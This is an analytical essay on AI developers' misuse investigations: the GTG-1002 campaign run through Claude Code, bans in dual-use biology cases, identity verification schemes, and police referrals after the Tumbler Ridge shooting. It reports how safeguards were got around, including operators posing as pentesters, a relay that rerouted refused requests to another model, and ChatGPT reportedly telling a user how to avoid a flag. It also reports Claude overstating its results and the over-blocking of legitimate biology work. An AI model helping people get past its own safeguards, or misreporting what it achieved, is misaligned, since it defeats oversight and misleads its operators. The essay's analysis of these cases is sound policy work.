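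If OpenAI had seen only the refusal, it might have counted the case as a success. Reading only the status report might have led it to think the campaign was bigger than it was, since people who write such reports have reason to impress their bosses.

OpenAI has the same difficulty with scams, where victims rarely post the evidence. It banned a network, very likely based in Cambodia, that used a fake dating service to cheat Indonesian men. The scammers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at once and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI says it could not verify this, although it also describes the network as "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month". It had better evidence in a case where scammers posed as lawyers who could recover stolen money. Public warnings from the FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms confirmed that the scam was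 real, but OpenAI still could not confirm the losses.

### The dispute over GTG-1002

The most public argument about corroboration followed Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The group had built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the system broke each attack into small jobs such as scanning a network or testing a password. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic said it had validated a handful of successful intrusions.

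Anthropic claimed that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the tactical work on its own. It inferred this from the pace and pattern of the activity, which peaked at thousands of requests, with several operations a second. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing their clients' defences. Each job looked legitimate, so the story was hard to disprove from any one request. It would have been easier to disprove by asking the targets whether they had hired testers.

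Claude's reports of success were unreliable. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check its results, and an investigator reading the same record would have to do the same. This is a good reason to want evidence from victims, because Claude's statement that it has taken over a server does not establish that it has. Anthropic notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, but it did not explain how it validated the successful intrusions.

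Critics wanted evidence they could check. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote on LinkedIn that the report contained no indicators of compromise, traces such as server addresses and file signatures that defenders can search for on their own networks. He added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing tools could detect them. A consultant quoted by The Stack made the same complaint about indicators, and heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes another researcher, Daniel Card, who called the report "a marketing stunt". Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wanted to know how often humans had stepped in and which tasks AI had really accelerated.

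Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, answered some of this in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others but did not want to publish them. Klein said people had built the framework, which was the hardest part, and reviewed Claude's results between steps. He estimated the work would have taken a team of about ten without Claude. For the link to China, he cited infrastructure and behaviour that overlapped with known groups, and targets that would interest China's Ministry of State Security. He also said the operators kept office hours and took weekends off.

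The complaint about missing indicators was fair, because without them outsiders could neither look for the group on their own networks nor test Anthropic's claims. But their absence is not evidence that Anthropic was wrong. Beaumont's point about ordinary techniques doesn't really contradict Anthropic, which had itself reported that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. The lack of public detail also made it easier for errors to spread. CyberScoop's article began by saying that the group had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had claimed about 30 targets and a handful of breaches.

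Later publications gave the campaign more official standing but added little independent evidence. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) summarised Anthropic's claims in a letter asking the company to testify. The MITRE ATT&CK catalogue now lists the campaign and attributes it to an actor with a likely link to China, but its description closely follows Anthropic's. The maximum risk score that Anthropic later gave the group was also the company's own assessment.

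Anthropic's September 2026 report was more useful. In it, Anthropic found that hackers of every kind it investigated had adopted the same way of working, and it described attacks in which agents ran for hours or days with very little supervision. Microsoft's findings on GTG-20006 add outside support for one of these cases. It is therefore harder to doubt that a model could do most of the work in a real intrusion. Anthropic also published indicators for several of the new cases, including web domains and a server address for the dating apps, so other investigators could look for them. The claims about the specific break-ins of September 2025 still rest mainly on Anthropic's word.

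### What waiting costs

The biggest problem with requiring confirmation is that it often arrives with the harm. When the phishing began, Google confirmed why UNC6418 had wanted the email addresses. Outside investigators of weapons programmes have traditionally worked from public sources and recovered hardware, so confirmation may have to wait until someone has fired the weapon. Anthropic found a pro-government operator in Kenya preparing fake grassroots posts for the 2027 election, and waiting to see whether real voters read them would defeat the purpose of finding them early.

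A developer that acts early also prevents some of the evidence that would have confirmed its suspicion. If it bans an account before the phishing emails go out, there will be no victims to confirm that the user meant to send them. OpenAI banned likely China-based users who had drafted flattering consulting offers to US officials and policy analysts, though it could not tell whether they had sent any emails. Counting only confirmed operations would leave out many of the cases where a ban worked best.

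Confirmation also takes partners and data that most developers lack. Few have anything like Mandiant, and even OpenAI began one of its investigations into Russian propaganda in Africa with a lead from Meta. Some operations are hard to see from outside. An Iranian hacker used Claude to build web pages that would deliver malware only to visitors from Iran, so a researcher elsewhere would have found nothing wrong. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for the state intelligence service. The system runs on the service's premises, and its operators have no reason to confirm anything.

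A developer with few partners can still follow leads from the account itself. An Iranian state-backed group gave Gemini a script containing the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google Threat Intelligence Group disrupt the group's campaign. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to one French advertising agency partly because the sites used the same hosting and their owner had registered them within ten weeks. A developer can make such checks without waiting for a victim to come forward, but only if the user has left something to trace.

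Outside checks also work best on groups that investigators already know. APT28 and Midnight Blizzard have long histories, so an analyst can compare a new server or piece of malware with years of earlier ones. The lone hacktivist who attacked European political parties through stolen API keys had no such history, but still got into at least 14 organisations. A developer that treats unconfirmed activity as experimentation will tend to underestimate newcomers, including the amateurs whom AI helps most.

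For known groups, the opposite risk is that analysts read ordinary activity as hostile. UNC2970, a North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters, asked Gemini about defence companies, technical jobs and salaries. Google Threat Intelligence Group treated this as reconnaissance, though it acknowledged that the activity resembled routine professional research. Google was probably right, given the group's record, but that record was nearly all of the evidence. If Google had wrongly attributed an ordinary recruiter's account to UNC2970, the recruiter's questions would have looked just as suspicious.

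## The view that access should depend on who the user is

Google could read the North Korean group's questions about defence jobs as reconnaissance only because it thought it knew who was asking. Some people argue that a developer should decide who may use its most dangerous capabilities before anyone asks for them, because when honest and harmful work produce the same requests, the developer can't tell them apart by reading more closely.

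Biology is the best example of how legitimate and dangerous work overlap. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives both examples and warns that skilled actors exploit this overlap by making dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

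Anthropic made the fullest argument for this view in September 2026, using five biology cases from its own service. In each case, it banned accounts that working scientists had used. It does not claim that these scientists intended harm, and it withholds their countries and institutions because naming those could put the scientists at risk.

### Three virus projects

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause weeks of fever and severe pain. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research, which alters an organism's genes to give it new or stronger properties. They wanted to find mutations that helped the virus spread or evade immunity, engineer those mutations into the virus, and select the variants that caused the most disease in live animals.

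Knowing which mutations matter could help people design vaccines and treatments for chikungunya, which has no licensed treatment. But the same work could produce a more dangerous virus, and because chikungunya circulates naturally, a deliberate release would be hard to tell from an ordinary outbreak. The location tipped the judgement. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Volz reported in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Jacob Klein said Anthropic didn't know whether anyone meant to weaponise the research, but that a military institution doing it was concerning. Armies also study tropical diseases to protect their own soldiers, so the location justifies little more than looking further.

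The classifier had blocked every exchange, but Anthropic still investigated and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. The platform hid that the scientists were in regions Anthropic doesn't serve, and it used a zero-retention service. Its developer also built a way to reroute requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. Claude wrote much of the rerouting code, which the developer had described to it as a fix for excessive refusals.

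Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told the affected AI labs and government authorities. The operator was back within days. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude later helped edit some of its outputs, which described the changes to the virus mainly as losses of function. That description may have been a disguise or an accurate account of the results. Anthropic inferred only that the project had gone beyond a proposal.

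The avian influenza researcher mentioned earlier exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The research was about how bird flu adapts to mammals and why it causes severe disease outside the lungs and airways. Viruses of this type have killed roughly half of people with confirmed infections, but they don't yet spread efficiently from person to person. The researcher planned to introduce mutations linked to mammalian adaptation and airborne spread.

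That knowledge could help scientists recognise a natural strain that is on its way to causing a pandemic, or help someone make such a strain. The plan concerned Anthropic, as did labels on the sequencing data, which suggested that the research group had physical samples of the virus. An accident at an honest laboratory could also be catastrophic, so the concern doesn't depend entirely on the researcher's intent. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so the researcher used two of its weakest models, which Anthropic estimated gave mostly clerical help.

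In the last virus case, a user had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox, in about an hour. The draft included the central hypothesis, experimental design, dosing and statistics. The work was for a state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities. It aimed to identify viral genes that shut down one of the body's antiviral defences, and to confirm that deleting such a gene weakened the virus in mice. Both a vaccine developer and someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen those genes would want to know this. The classifiers allowed the work because it explicitly focused on weakening the virus.

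The account looked much more suspicious than the application did. Someone had created it from a random email address shortly before use, and the operator's logins came through proxies shared with a banned account farm. The account was a reseller relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. But this is evidence about the reseller, and the scientist may have known only that they were buying access to Claude.

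### Two toxin projects

In another case, a researcher used Claude to build an atlas of venom peptides, which are small protein-like molecules, and then a system for optimising them. The stated goal was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. This is plausible because doctors already use tiny doses of botulinum toxin to treat migraines, and researchers have tested a pufferfish toxin against cancer pain. But the atlas also contained starting points for paralysing molecules related to toxins on the control list of the Australia Group, a group of governments that coordinates export controls.

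Anthropic's two main reasons for concern are that the work was part of a state-supported programme and that international compliance assessments had raised concerns about this class of toxins in that location, including the use of AI to develop them as weapons. Anthropic also notes that the researchers cited articles on the dual-use risks of protein design. The citations show that they knew about the risks, but a responsible scientist would cite the same articles.

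In the final case, a researcher was redesigning several toxins for a national research programme, again mostly for medical purposes. The work covered part of a bacterial toxin and a protein from a haemorrhagic-fever virus on the World Health Organization's list of priority diseases. The researcher used Claude to write quarterly progress reports and told it to keep the descriptions of both vague. Scientists sometimes do this to protect unpublished results or a patent, but someone hiding weapons work would do it too, and it is the most suspicious detail in either toxin case. However, the researcher had evidently told Claude enough for Anthropic to notice what the reports left out, so the vagueness was probably meant for the reports' readers.

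The classifiers let most of this work through by design, because Anthropic had built them to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic banned both toxin researchers for evading its regional restrictions. It concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use work, and that the only safe way to offer frontier biology capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

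The cases are good evidence for the first half of that conclusion but weaker evidence for the second. The users in all five had already got round a location restriction, and Anthropic had not verified any of them, so the cases don't show whether a verification programme would have admitted the right people.

Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the findings before publication, told Volz that the users were state-sponsored biological weapons developers. He wants only trusted researchers to have access to such models, since Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop banned weapons. Such programmes are a reason to worry about scientists at state institutions in general, but nothing Anthropic published establishes that these scientists worked for a weapons programme.

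Anthropic's own sweep suggests that most such scientists do not. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Anthropic doesn't say how many had such potential, and even that number would not be a count of weapons projects, because vaccine research has dual-use potential too.

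### What could count against suspicion

A developer shouldn't dismiss an openly hostile user as an amateur, because people who are good at their work can be careless about what they tell a model. Anthropic says that openly malicious users are often unsophisticated, which is a sensible warning against relying on confessions, but its own report has several counterexamples. The Russian procurement manager described the evasion of trade controls in writing, and a user compiling dossiers on religious leaders told Claude that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state.

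The comparison with Biopreparat extends the argument by suggesting that even a sincere scientist may be working on a weapon. Anthropic's source is Ken Alibek, who became the Soviet programme's first deputy director and defected to the United States in 1992. Alibek described scientists who learned the real purpose of their work only when they were promoted into an inner circle. This is one insider's account, and it is better evidence that such ignorance was possible than of how common it was. If Alibek is right, reading such a scientist's conversations would not reveal the programme's purpose, because the scientist didn't know it.

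An innocent description of a user's work does little to clear the user, but it is no reason to suspect them more. If it were, everyone could look guilty, because a user who states a harmful aim is dangerous, a user who states a medical aim may be hiding a harmful one, and a user who sincerely believes in the medical aim may have been deceived. Suppose that 95% of weapons scientists and 99% of ordinary scientists describe their work to a model as medical or basic research. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 divided by 0.99, or about 0.96, so a developer who started with a 1 in 100 suspicion should still have a suspicion of about 1 in 100 after reading the description.

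A project is more likely to be legitimate if the scientists publish their methods, if outside biosafety reviewers can inspect the laboratory, or if the researchers discard dangerous candidates as they go. A state could fake any of these, but faking them takes effort and carries some risk of exposure, so they are stronger evidence than a user's word. Most of this evidence doesn't appear in the account's activity, and because Anthropic withheld the names, independent scientists can't look for it either.

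Anthropic did not treat reassuring details consistently. The focus on weakening the virus helped the orthopoxvirus application get past the classifiers, whereas the chikungunya project remained under suspicion even though its later documents also emphasised loss of function. The difference is defensible because the chikungunya scientists had earlier proposed the opposite. But a developer should decide in advance which evidence would change its mind, or it will tend to find a sinister explanation for whatever turns up.

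### How verification works

Verification is furthest along in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026, and OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has two. Both require more proof from users who want access to more dangerous capabilities.

| Tier | Who can apply | What the developer checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID, business registration for organisations, account security | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities |
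| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Also proof of professional testing work and stricter security, including staff background checks | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Also authority to test critical systems, reviewed with the US government | Testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
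| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity, intended use, and a hardware security key for individuals | Fewer refusals on some models for defensive work |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | The organisation, its security skills and its planned work | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and specialised cyber models |

OpenAI's process for individuals includes a government ID check and know-your-customer checks like those banks run, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Applicants for Daybreak Blue must be at least 18.

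The authorised tester in the password-stealer example would gain the most from such a programme. To get Red Team Access, an established testing firm needs a recognised credential, such as an accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued vulnerability. A smaller firm can support its application with a redacted client contract or test report. An in-house team has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic also requires separate approval for work on behalf of clients. These requirements give Anthropic some evidence of the permission that it could not see in the account, although it seems to rely on the team's word for each test.

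Verified users still face limits. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent, and by default it retains data from everyone in the programme to look for misuse. OpenAI does not expect its identity and use-case checks to prevent all misuse, and combines them with its other safeguards. Both companies therefore use verification in addition to judging conduct, and a verified user who starts attacking strangers should still be flagged.

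In biology, developers mostly verify institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants who want to use its main models to prove their identity and affiliation and describe a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. The institution must have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insider misuse and a named person who oversees access, and it must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse.

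According to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), organisations that use OpenAI's separate biology model must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have proper safety oversight, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives select institutions more detailed answers on dual-use topics, but still blocks anything associated with weaponisation.

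Anthropic sells one model under two sets of safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and sends research-level biology requests to a less capable model. Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser restrictions for vetted users. Biologists can get it through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government.

### Stolen and borrowed identities

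A developer can verify who owns an account and still not know who is using it. In one series of intrusions, associates of the ShinyHunters extortion group stole a victim's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic points out that a stolen key gives criminals cover as well as free computing, because their activity appears to come from the key's legitimate owner. If that owner is a verified security firm, the attack will also look like the firm's normal work.

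The verification programmes have rules to limit this. Anthropic requires members to replace API keys at least every seven days, which would have cut those three weeks to one at most. From December 15, 2026, it will stop allowing long-lived keys even in the lowest tier. But replacing a key doesn't help if the thief still has access to the owner's computer. One criminal operation infected people with malware disguised as AI software, which kept collecting new logins after the victims reset the old ones.

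Criminals can hijack the identity check too. A Russian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 sent people to fake verification pages that passed their details on to a real service. The victims completed a genuine identity check, and the group took over their verified sessions. The same method could give criminals a verified AI account in the name of someone who doesn't know the account exists.

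The group also tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, attacking about thirty AI companies in four days, and failed every time. Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved its Fable or Mythos models. This is encouraging evidence that a developer can keep determined criminals away from a restricted model. It is weaker evidence for identity checks, because Fable was open to the public with strict classifiers, and few people had access to Mythos.

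Resellers are a harder problem for ordinary accounts than for verified ones. OpenAI bars Daybreak members from reselling or passing on their access, and Anthropic treats unapproved service to customers as grounds for removal. Requests relayed from a dozen unrelated people should also stand out more in an account that is supposed to belong to one security team. But checking the direct customer may still miss the actual user. After the first bans, users of the chikungunya platform kept reaching Claude through business partners with zero-retention agreements, so Anthropic's direct customer was not the person doing the research.

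### A real affiliation with a harmful purpose

Even a perfect identity check only establishes who someone is. Biopreparat's scientists had real qualifications and worked at real institutes, and most could have described a purpose that fitted their institute's stated mission. A check of identity and affiliation would have given little reason to exclude them, apart from their country. Questions about safety oversight and outside inspection might have been more effective, but the institute itself would have answered them.

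Professional credentials have the same weakness in cybersecurity. One attacker in the ShinyHunters cases claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that they had also broken into and extorted. Anthropic accepts applications for Defense Access from bug bounty hunters, who earn such rewards. Two members of an espionage operation in China also had backgrounds that would look like a good reason to trust them in another context. Both were computing undergraduates, and one had been an intern at a security company and was applying for a job at another.

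Verification is much better at catching people who lie about who they are. The user drafting the anti-torpedo specification, for example, posed as a manufacturer in the US defence sector. Asking for a business registration number would have made that story harder to maintain.

### Who pays for the restriction

This approach mainly burdens honest people who don't fit the categories. A writer for the security site AppSec Santa (2026) asked Claude Code to help explain malware that targeted Claude Code. Claude Code refused and pointed the writer to the Cyber Verification Program. An independent researcher in that position can apply for Defense Access, which covers malware analysis, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. A freelance penetration tester is worse off, because individuals can't get Red Team Access. A new firm without a recognised credential must wait until it has been registered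 for a year, and it must employ at least two certified testers.

Verified users can also lose their access through no fault of their own. OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue after finding a technical error in its verification process, and told them to apply again with no guarantee of approval.

Biologists have had a bigger problem, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. In August 2026 it cut these interventions by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday health and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The verification programmes are meant to fix this, but a biologist without an institution can't meet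 OpenAI's conditions, however good their project is.

A user's location matters as much as their affiliation. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and it limited GPT‑Rosalind to American customers for its first five months. Anthropic first released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations. Governments can also cut off everyone abroad at once. Turner's *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* reports that US export controls did this for a time with Fable 5.

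Scientists in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve have no verification programme to apply to. Most of the research that Anthropic found in its sweep was ordinary civilian science, so a good programme would admit most of these scientists. As it is, they can't get access without breaking the rules, for example by buying it from a reseller that hides who they are.

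## Two views on when to warn the police

Verifying a user's identity does little to prevent violence, because anyone can write to a chatbot about killing someone, and knowing who they are doesn't show whether they mean it. Banning the user may not help much either, since they don't need a model to fire a gun. The police can visit the user, look for weapons and warn the intended victim, but they may not know about the conversation unless the developer tells them.

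Some people want developers to make these referrals early. In Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*, David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, calls for a national minimum threshold because companies "cannot be trusted to set their own". Giansante, in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, compares AI developers with banks, which must report transactions linked to money laundering, and with health professionals, who must report patients they think pose a serious threat. Giansante argues that companies that choose their own threshold, and lose nothing by getting it wrong, will tend to do nothing. On this view, a reviewer who is worried enough about a user should let someone with more information decide, even without being sure that the user is dangerous.

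A woman suing OpenAI in California alleges that the company did not share its concerns about her stalker. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, her complaint states that OpenAI deactivated his account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and that human reviewers looked at the account the next day and restored it. The account included a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and the names of people he was targeting. Police later arrested the man, and he faces charges of assault with a deadly weapon and communicating bomb threats.

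Others think a developer should wait for strong evidence of imminent harm. OpenAI took this position in 2025 and has defended it partly on grounds of privacy. In an interview quoted in The Daily Wire's *Criminal Investigation Targets ChatGPT After What Gunman Did With AI*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wants conversations with AI to have a legal privilege like those with doctors and lawyers. The government could then not get them even with a subpoena. Altman was talking about government demands rather than voluntary disclosure by companies, but the privilege would do little for users if the company often gave their conversations to the police itself.

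OpenAI makes a narrower argument in court, where a woman is suing it over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Florida's attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation and is demanding OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats, going back to March 2024, according to Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026).

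### Tumbler Ridge

The case that did most to sharpen this disagreement began in June 2025, when OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence. Human reviewers examined the account, and OpenAI banned it. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) cites Wall Street Journal reporting that some of the safety staff wanted to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI decided not to. O’Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, later explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

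On February 10, 2026, the account's 18-year-old owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The victims were her mother and 11-year-old brother at home, and five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. She then killed herself. OpenAI told the police about the banned account only after the shooting. Once the police had named her, OpenAI found that she had also used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

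In September, Mark Follman of the magazine Mother Jones reported on large parts of both accounts. According to Vennavally-Rao's summary, the conversations included discussions of firearms and explosives, long fantasies about mass killing, and talk of becoming notorious. ChatGPT refused some requests, but it also reportedly explained to the user why OpenAI had flagged the first account and how to avoid another flag. Her last exchanges, on the day of the attack, were about when in the school day shootings happen. Follman asked OpenAI whether it had ever flagged the second account and got no answer.

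Some of this material is much more alarming than a conversation about gun violence, but the reviewers of June 2025 could not have read what she wrote months later. Their decision has to be judged on the first account, whose contents OpenAI has not published. The second account is better evidence against banning a worrying user without telling anyone, because the ban didn't stop her using ChatGPT and left OpenAI unaware of what she was doing there. The police could have monitored her, but they didn't know about the ban.

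Canadian ministers met OpenAI two weeks after the shooting and said they were disappointed. In the letter that followed, O'Leary promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the thresholds of the automated systems. Eby called the changes "cold comfort". British Columbia's government has said it is pursuing legal options against the company, and several victims and their families have sued.

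paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) describes another dispute, between OpenAI and the province's privacy commissioner. The commissioner's office asked in February for information about OpenAI's policies and ChatGPT's exchanges with the shooter. It says the company did not comply, so it opened an investigation in June and in September ordered the company to hand over the information. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. The investigation covers how ChatGPT used personal information and whether its answers could have influenced the shooter. It does not cover the decision not to call the police, but the documents may be the best chance of finding out what OpenAI knew in June 2025.

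### From planning to risk

Under its older threshold, OpenAI looked for a plan. The clearest plans have a target, a means and a time, and a reviewer can check the text for each. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI's present criteria are more flexible and don't require a user to mention any of the three. She added that under these criteria OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025.

Two invented users show the difference. One writes that he will shoot his manager on Friday with his brother's rifle. The other never names a victim, but over six weeks he asks about past massacres, complains that he has nothing left since losing his job, and writes that people will remember him. The older threshold clearly covers the first man but probably not the second, while the new criteria could cover both.

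The drawback is that a crime novelist or a lonely person with a morbid interest could write much of what the second man wrote. Reviewers can reread a message to check whether it names a target, but rereading may not settle a disagreement about whether its author is dangerous. OpenAI now has mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases, which is sensible, but they are still judging someone they have never met.

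OpenAI still requires the risk to be "imminent", and it's hard to see how the June 2025 account would qualify, because the attack came more than seven months after the ban. Either OpenAI now interprets the word loosely, or its statement that it would refer the account partly reflects hindsight.

The date of the change matters too. O'Leary wrote on February 26 that OpenAI had consulted experts on the criteria "several months ago", so it may well have had the new criteria before the shooting. Global News asked exactly when the change took effect and got no answer. If the change came before the shooting, OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to the accounts it had already banned for violence. O'Leary did not mention any such review. Since the company had already found these accounts, reviewing them would have been a fairly easy way to catch people the old rule had missed.

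### Making a threat and posing one

Police forces, schools and employers use behavioural threat assessment to judge whether someone is likely to attack. Much of it comes from the US Secret Service's research on people who attacked public figures and, later, schools. The method distinguishes between making a threat, which means saying that you will hurt somebody, and posing one, which means moving towards doing it, whether or not you have said so.

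In 2002, the Secret Service and the US Department of Education published a study of 37 school attacks. Only 17% of the attackers had directly threatened their targets beforehand, but in 81% of the attacks at least one other person, usually a friend or another student, had known that the attacker was thinking about or planning it. Users also confide in chatbots, so chat logs may contain warnings that the victim never gets. However, the study covered only attackers, so it doesn't show how many teenagers tell a friend such things and never hurt anyone.

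An assessment team wants to know what the person has done as well as what they have said. It looks for a grievance, a fixation, an interest in earlier attackers, a recent loss, past violence, access to weapons and attempts to get near the target. It also looks for reasons to expect restraint, such as a supportive family. Team members talk to people who know the person, and often to the person as well.

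A chat log can be very good evidence of a grievance or a fixation, but it reveals little about most other risk factors. Reviewers can't see whether there is a gun in the house, whether the user has been waiting outside someone's workplace, or what the user's family has noticed, unless the user mentions it, and the user may be making it up. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the Canadian authorities are looking into the shooter's access to weapons at home. The police could have investigated that in 2025, while OpenAI had no way to. It is unclear whether the police would have found grounds to act.

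This gap supports both sides. If developers can only do half of the assessment, it makes sense for them to pass worrying cases to people who can do the other half. But that only works if those people do it, and a police force without a trained team may just send two officers to the person's home.

### The Florida referrals

The other half of the assessment mattered in a case that OpenAI referred to the FBI in 2026. Berrien reports in *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats* that a 25-year-old man in Florida told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and described waiting for her at her gym with weapons. OpenAI gave federal agents two months of his messages, and the agents passed them to the local sheriff. A deputy who read the messages saw rehearsal and planning rather than "vague emotional outbursts".

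Outside the account, the man was already stalking her. She had blocked him on several platforms, but he kept texting her from temporary numbers. Once, while she was at her gym, he sent her a text containing only its name. Deputies arrested him in May. In August he accepted a plea deal that gave him eight years' probation, two of them with an ankle monitor, and no felony conviction. The judge said he allowed the deal only because the victim had agreed to it. The man's lawyer described what happened as a mental health episode and said his client owned no guns.

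If the lawyer is right, the man named a weapon he didn't have, so a stated means is weaker evidence than it looks. But the harassment was real, and the woman had good reason to want the police involved whether or not he would have attacked her. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, concludes that the referral "plausibly prevented harm", which seems fair. The case is still a poor argument for the newer criteria, because the man had given a target, a weapon and a deadline, and OpenAI would probably have referred him under its old threshold too.

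Less is public about Anthropic's practice, but the company has made at least one similar referral. Dellinger (2026), in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*, describes a 30-year-old woman who allegedly wrote to Claude early on September 26 that she was about to shoot up the sheriff's office. About 20 hours later, she allegedly wrote that it was the last chance and that she had got a new gun that day. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, its reviewers judged them serious, and the company alerted the authorities. Police arrested her at home without incident and charged her with making written threats, a felony with a maximum sentence of 15 years. She told them she used Claude like a diary.

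Anthropic's rule for emergencies resembles OpenAI's stricter one. It allows the company to disclose a user's information if it believes that an emergency may lead to imminent physical harm or death and that immediate disclosure may avert it. The woman's messages easily meet this standard, since they named a place, a weapon and a time. Her case doesn't show what Anthropic would do about a user who wrote about violence for weeks without naming anyone.

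### Over 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI gave its first quarterly figure in a post of October 30, 2026, titled *Community safety report and new protections for teens*, writing that it "made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) notes that outsiders can't check this figure. Press reports had put the earlier number at 15 to 30 a year. OpenAI did not confirm that number in the post, but if it is right, referrals are now more than 25 times as frequent.

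The looser criteria probably explain part of the increase, but better detection, more users and more reviewers could also have contributed. OpenAI may have had a lot of catching up to do as well. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read.

It is hard to judge from the total whether the referrals were right. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI did not disclose which countries the referrals went to, how many concerned a specific victim, or how many led to arrests or charges. It also gave no number of users or conversations for comparison. Two hundred referrals is a tiny number for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but it would still be too many if most of the people referred were harmless.

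OpenAI also wrote that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories. One covers a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, apparently the Florida case above. The other, as Rijo describes it, is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil whom the authorities accuse of using ChatGPT for two months to talk through killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the farmer for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

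Both arrests came before the third quarter began, the Florida man's in May and the other on June 20, 54 days before August 13. So neither case is among the 200, and there is no public information about what happened to the people involved in those 200.

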